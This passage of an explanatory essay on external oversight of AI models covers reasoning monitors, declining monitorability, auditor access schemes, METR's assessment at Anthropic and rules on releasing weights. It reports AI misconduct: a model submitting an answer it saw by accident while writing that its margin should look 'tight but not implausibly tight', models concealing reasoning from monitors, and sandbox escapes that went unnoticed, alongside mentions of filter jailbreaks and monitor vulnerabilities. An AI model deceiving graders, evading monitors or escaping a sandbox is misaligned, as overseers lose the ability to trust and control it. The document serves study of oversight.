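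Anthropic later ran a scan that found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which suggests that anyone who looked in the right place could have found the evidence. The company also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists other possible gaps, including that models may be better at acting covertly and more aware of being tested than the company believes.

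### Reading a model's reasoning

An audit before release can't cover everything a model will later do, so developers also watch models at work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often another language model. It reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes while planning them, or both, and can stop an action before it does harm.

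A model's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions don't show. When Claude submitted the answer it had seen by accident, a record of its actions might have shown only a correct figure with a sensible margin of error. But Claude had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Overseers could understand this without the weights, but they needed the full reasoning, which developers often withhold from users to make copying harder.

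A monitor can expect to find useful evidence in a model's reasoning as long as the model needs to write that reasoning down. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so for a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor sees less if the model can do more without writing, or can choose what to leave out. In April 2026, models were still poor at a similar task, keeping a password secret even in their reasoning. Anthropic gave several models a password and had an investigator try to extract it, and none of them kept it secret reliably over long conversations.

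UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's coverage of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Previously tested models could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

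The institute also tested a monitor that read only actions. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The institute used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and one that also read the model's reasoning might have caught more.

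Most of this evidence shows what models can do when instructed and reveals little about what they do unprompted, a point OpenAI makes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that such models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but it found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still takes seriously the trend toward models that are harder to monitor. The Stack reports that the institute, in an independent review, agreed with OpenAI that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

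In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned of such a decline in May 2026, after 25 expert interviews and a literature review. Their report covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training that makes it honest about itself. They expect the basis of current oversight to weaken unless developers act, and recommend that developers track and report the changes, design systems that overseers can still inspect, and develop fallback methods. If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will depend more on activations, which outsiders can't read in a closed model unless the developer lets them.

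## Can overseers be given access that attackers do not get?

Developers already give their own engineers access that the public doesn't get, because the engineers need the weights to do their jobs. Letting in an outside overseer extends that trust to another organisation. The overseer has to learn enough to find faults without leaving with information that would help an attacker, which is difficult because a description of a fault often also shows how to exploit it.

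### Auditors on the premises

Auditors can work inside the company and run their analyses on its machines without taking the weights away. This is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

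In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Having auditors work on site protects a model's weights better than it protects what the auditors learn. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A list of those vulnerabilities would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

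Auditors also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

The arrangement also depends on the developer's goodwill, since the developer chooses the auditor and needn't invite her back. In an early example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. But METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

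### Vetted researchers

Most researchers cannot work in a developer's office, but some can get tiered access, in which a developer checks applicants and gives those it approves more than ordinary users get, such as a model without its filters. The UK institute's testers had this kind of access when they used a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

A developer keeps more control over a model when it gives researchers accounts instead of a copy of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. If Meta had kept the model on its own servers and given the researchers accounts, it could have closed the account of anyone who broke the rules. People can still steal or share accounts, but the developer can monitor how they are used.

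Vetting also keeps out people who might find problems. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith research, because researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. They thought the companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because they weren't independent of the companies' interests. They proposed that developers promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules, so that outsiders could investigate without asking the developer to approve each project.

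### Tests inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, so the developer and the auditor can each check that this is the program they agreed on. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the auditor sends her encrypted test questions, and the program runs the test and releases only the result. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model to answer the questions because it never sees them.

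OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, so the trial tested the procedure without putting anything valuable at risk.

The two sides also have to limit what the program can release, since otherwise it could output the weights. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so a program limited to one megabyte of output can reveal at most one part in 140,000 of the weights. But a working jailbreak may take up only a few hundred bytes, so a size limit does little to keep the model's weak points secret.

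Both sides have to trust the chip. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. It extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and someone with such a key can fake the check on the program. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the danger depends on who houses it. A developer that houses it could read the auditor's questions or fake the result, and an auditor who houses it could copy the model's weights.

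An enclave also suits a fixed test better than an investigation, because an auditor who notices something odd halfway through can't follow it up unless the agreed program allows it.

### Proofs about a model

Cryptographers can remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model,

c = H(W, r),

where W is the weights, r a secret random number and H a hash function. Nobody can practically work out the weights from c, and the developer can't find different weights that give the same c. For an input x and an output y, it then gives a zero-knowledge proof of the statement

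"there are W and r such that c = H(W, r) and f_W(x) = y",

where f_W is the model with those weights. The auditor learns that the committed model produced this answer, and nothing more about the weights. If the company attaches such proofs to its replies to customers, using the same c, it can't show the auditor one model and run another.

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 runs would take more than ten days, and a larger model would take longer. Such systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with a version that rounds differently, so the model in the proof may occasionally choose a different token than the deployed model.

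A proof keeps the weights secret, but the developer still sees the auditor's questions because it needs them to compute the answers. Like any test by queries, the proof also covers only the inputs the auditor chose.

### Public rules, private filters and hidden reasoning

A developer can also publish what it wants a model to do while hiding how it enforces this. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Anyone can compare a model's behaviour with these documents and report a breach. The companies keep the details of their filters private, because someone who knew what a filter blocks could get past it more easily.

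In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a set of filters. It had published the method for training them, but not the filters themselves. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a single approach that worked on every question. The filters made attacks slow and difficult, but the test had no comparison group of attackers who could read them, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty was due to secrecy.

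A public document doesn't prove that the model follows it, so outsiders still have to test the model.

Developers similarly give their monitors the full reasoning text and users a summary, which makes copying harder but not impossible. Outsiders can't check what the monitors read unless the developers give them access to it too. METR has had this access to internal models at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish.

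### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had good access but couldn't publish most of the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution to the research is a plausible cause.

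The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

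For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended significantly on it. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

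Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

The public can check only part of the case for these estimates. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe the speed-up was small. METR had further reasons for settling on about two, but the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details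 of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it, so other experts might have read it differently.

The public also can't learn how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached any conclusion.

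The assessment still gave the public information it could not have found for itself. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

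Anthropic gained outside support for conclusions that it broadly shares, while giving competitors little they could use. METR gained data that few outsiders see, but it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. Its access had not stopped it from criticising Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

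Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the missing evidence might show competitors how to work faster. Nobody has said that it would help anyone jailbreak Claude. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in late November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calling this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) asked the same day, in a letter with the same title, for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from Parliament.

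Byrne's argument is good if the committee can keep the material secret. Each new reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few more readers independent of Anthropic would make the conclusions much easier to trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should also see the full report and subpoena it if necessary.

Confidential readers can't resolve every question, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI auditor therefore often has to use her own judgment, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis is hidden.

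### What governments ask for

Outside audits have so far depended mostly on developers' consent. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced deadlines for the six companies that signed its AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

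The European Union's powers are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 allows it to request access through the developer's interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

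The article doesn't mention weights, so companies and the Commission may disagree about how deep the access should go. It lets the Commission inspect a model when there is a reason to, but doesn't require it to audit every model. The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the companies, including whether the law should require safety testing before release.

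### Why releasing the weights is different

All these arrangements let a developer choose who can inspect its model and change that decision later. It loses both options once it publishes the weights, because auditors and attackers can download the same file, and the developer can't recall their copies or make them install a safer version.

Supporters of release can point out that developers give access to the wrong people, or to too few. Publishing the weights gives access to researchers whom no company would have invited, and they can publish their findings without anyone's approval. Other people can repeat the work on exactly the same model, even years later. Arditi and colleagues' discovery of the refusal direction and Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 test models both depended on open weights. Users benefit too, because someone who runs a model herself knows that nobody has changed it since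 she tested it.

But open weights are not a substitute for an audit, because they don't include everything an overseer needs. A developer can publish a model's weights and still hide the training data, the internal test results and the incidents it knows about. METR could not have answered its question about Anthropic's research by studying a model's weights, because the answer was in company records.

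The case against releasing a model's weights is that attackers gain at least as much as researchers, because they can remove the safeguards and rehearse attacks in private. Researchers can get much of the same access through an audit or a vetted account, but attackers usually can't. Release therefore helps attackers more than it helps researchers who already have such access, though it greatly helps researchers who wouldn't otherwise get it. If an equally capable open model already exists, another release adds little for either group.

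Because release is permanent, it can make sense to wait even when a release would probably be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that releasing a model would do good worth 10 and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth 60. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

on average. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true but reduce the benefit to 8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the harm to 5. Releasing it at once would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake.

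OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November while it looked for signs of misuse. This approach works only if the smaller versions reveal the dangers of the larger ones and no competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Developers may also learn little by waiting, since nobody can observe how attackers would use weights they don't have.

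### What a developer can take back

A developer cannot take back information once others have read it, but can sometimes make it useless by changing what it describes. For example, a company that publishes a password by mistake can change the password. The table considers whether this is possible for six things a developer might disclose.

| Disclosed | Who benefits | Who can exploit it | Can the developer reverse it? |
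|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outside researchers, and customers who run their own copy | Attackers who remove refusals, rehearse in private or prepare attacks on other models | No |
| Token probabilities | Evaluators measuring rare behaviour, and programmers who build on the model | Attackers searching for a better prompt, and companies copying the model | Mostly, by no longer returning them, though people keep what they have collected |
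| System prompt | Users and researchers checking for hidden instructions | Competitors cloning the application, and attackers who learn its rules and tools | Partly, by replacing the prompt and any exposed keys, though clones remain |
| Reasoning text | Users checking an answer, and overseers looking for misconduct | Companies training a copy, and people looking for private data | Only for future text |
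| Decision rules | Trading partners, and the agent itself if the rule deters threats | Opponents looking for profitable responses, and extortionists if the agent gives in | Usually, by changing the rule, but a binding commitment is useful only if nobody can |
| Audit findings | Regulators, the public and other developers | Attackers until the developer fixes the fault, and competitors if the findings reveal methods | No, but the developer can often fix the fault before publication |
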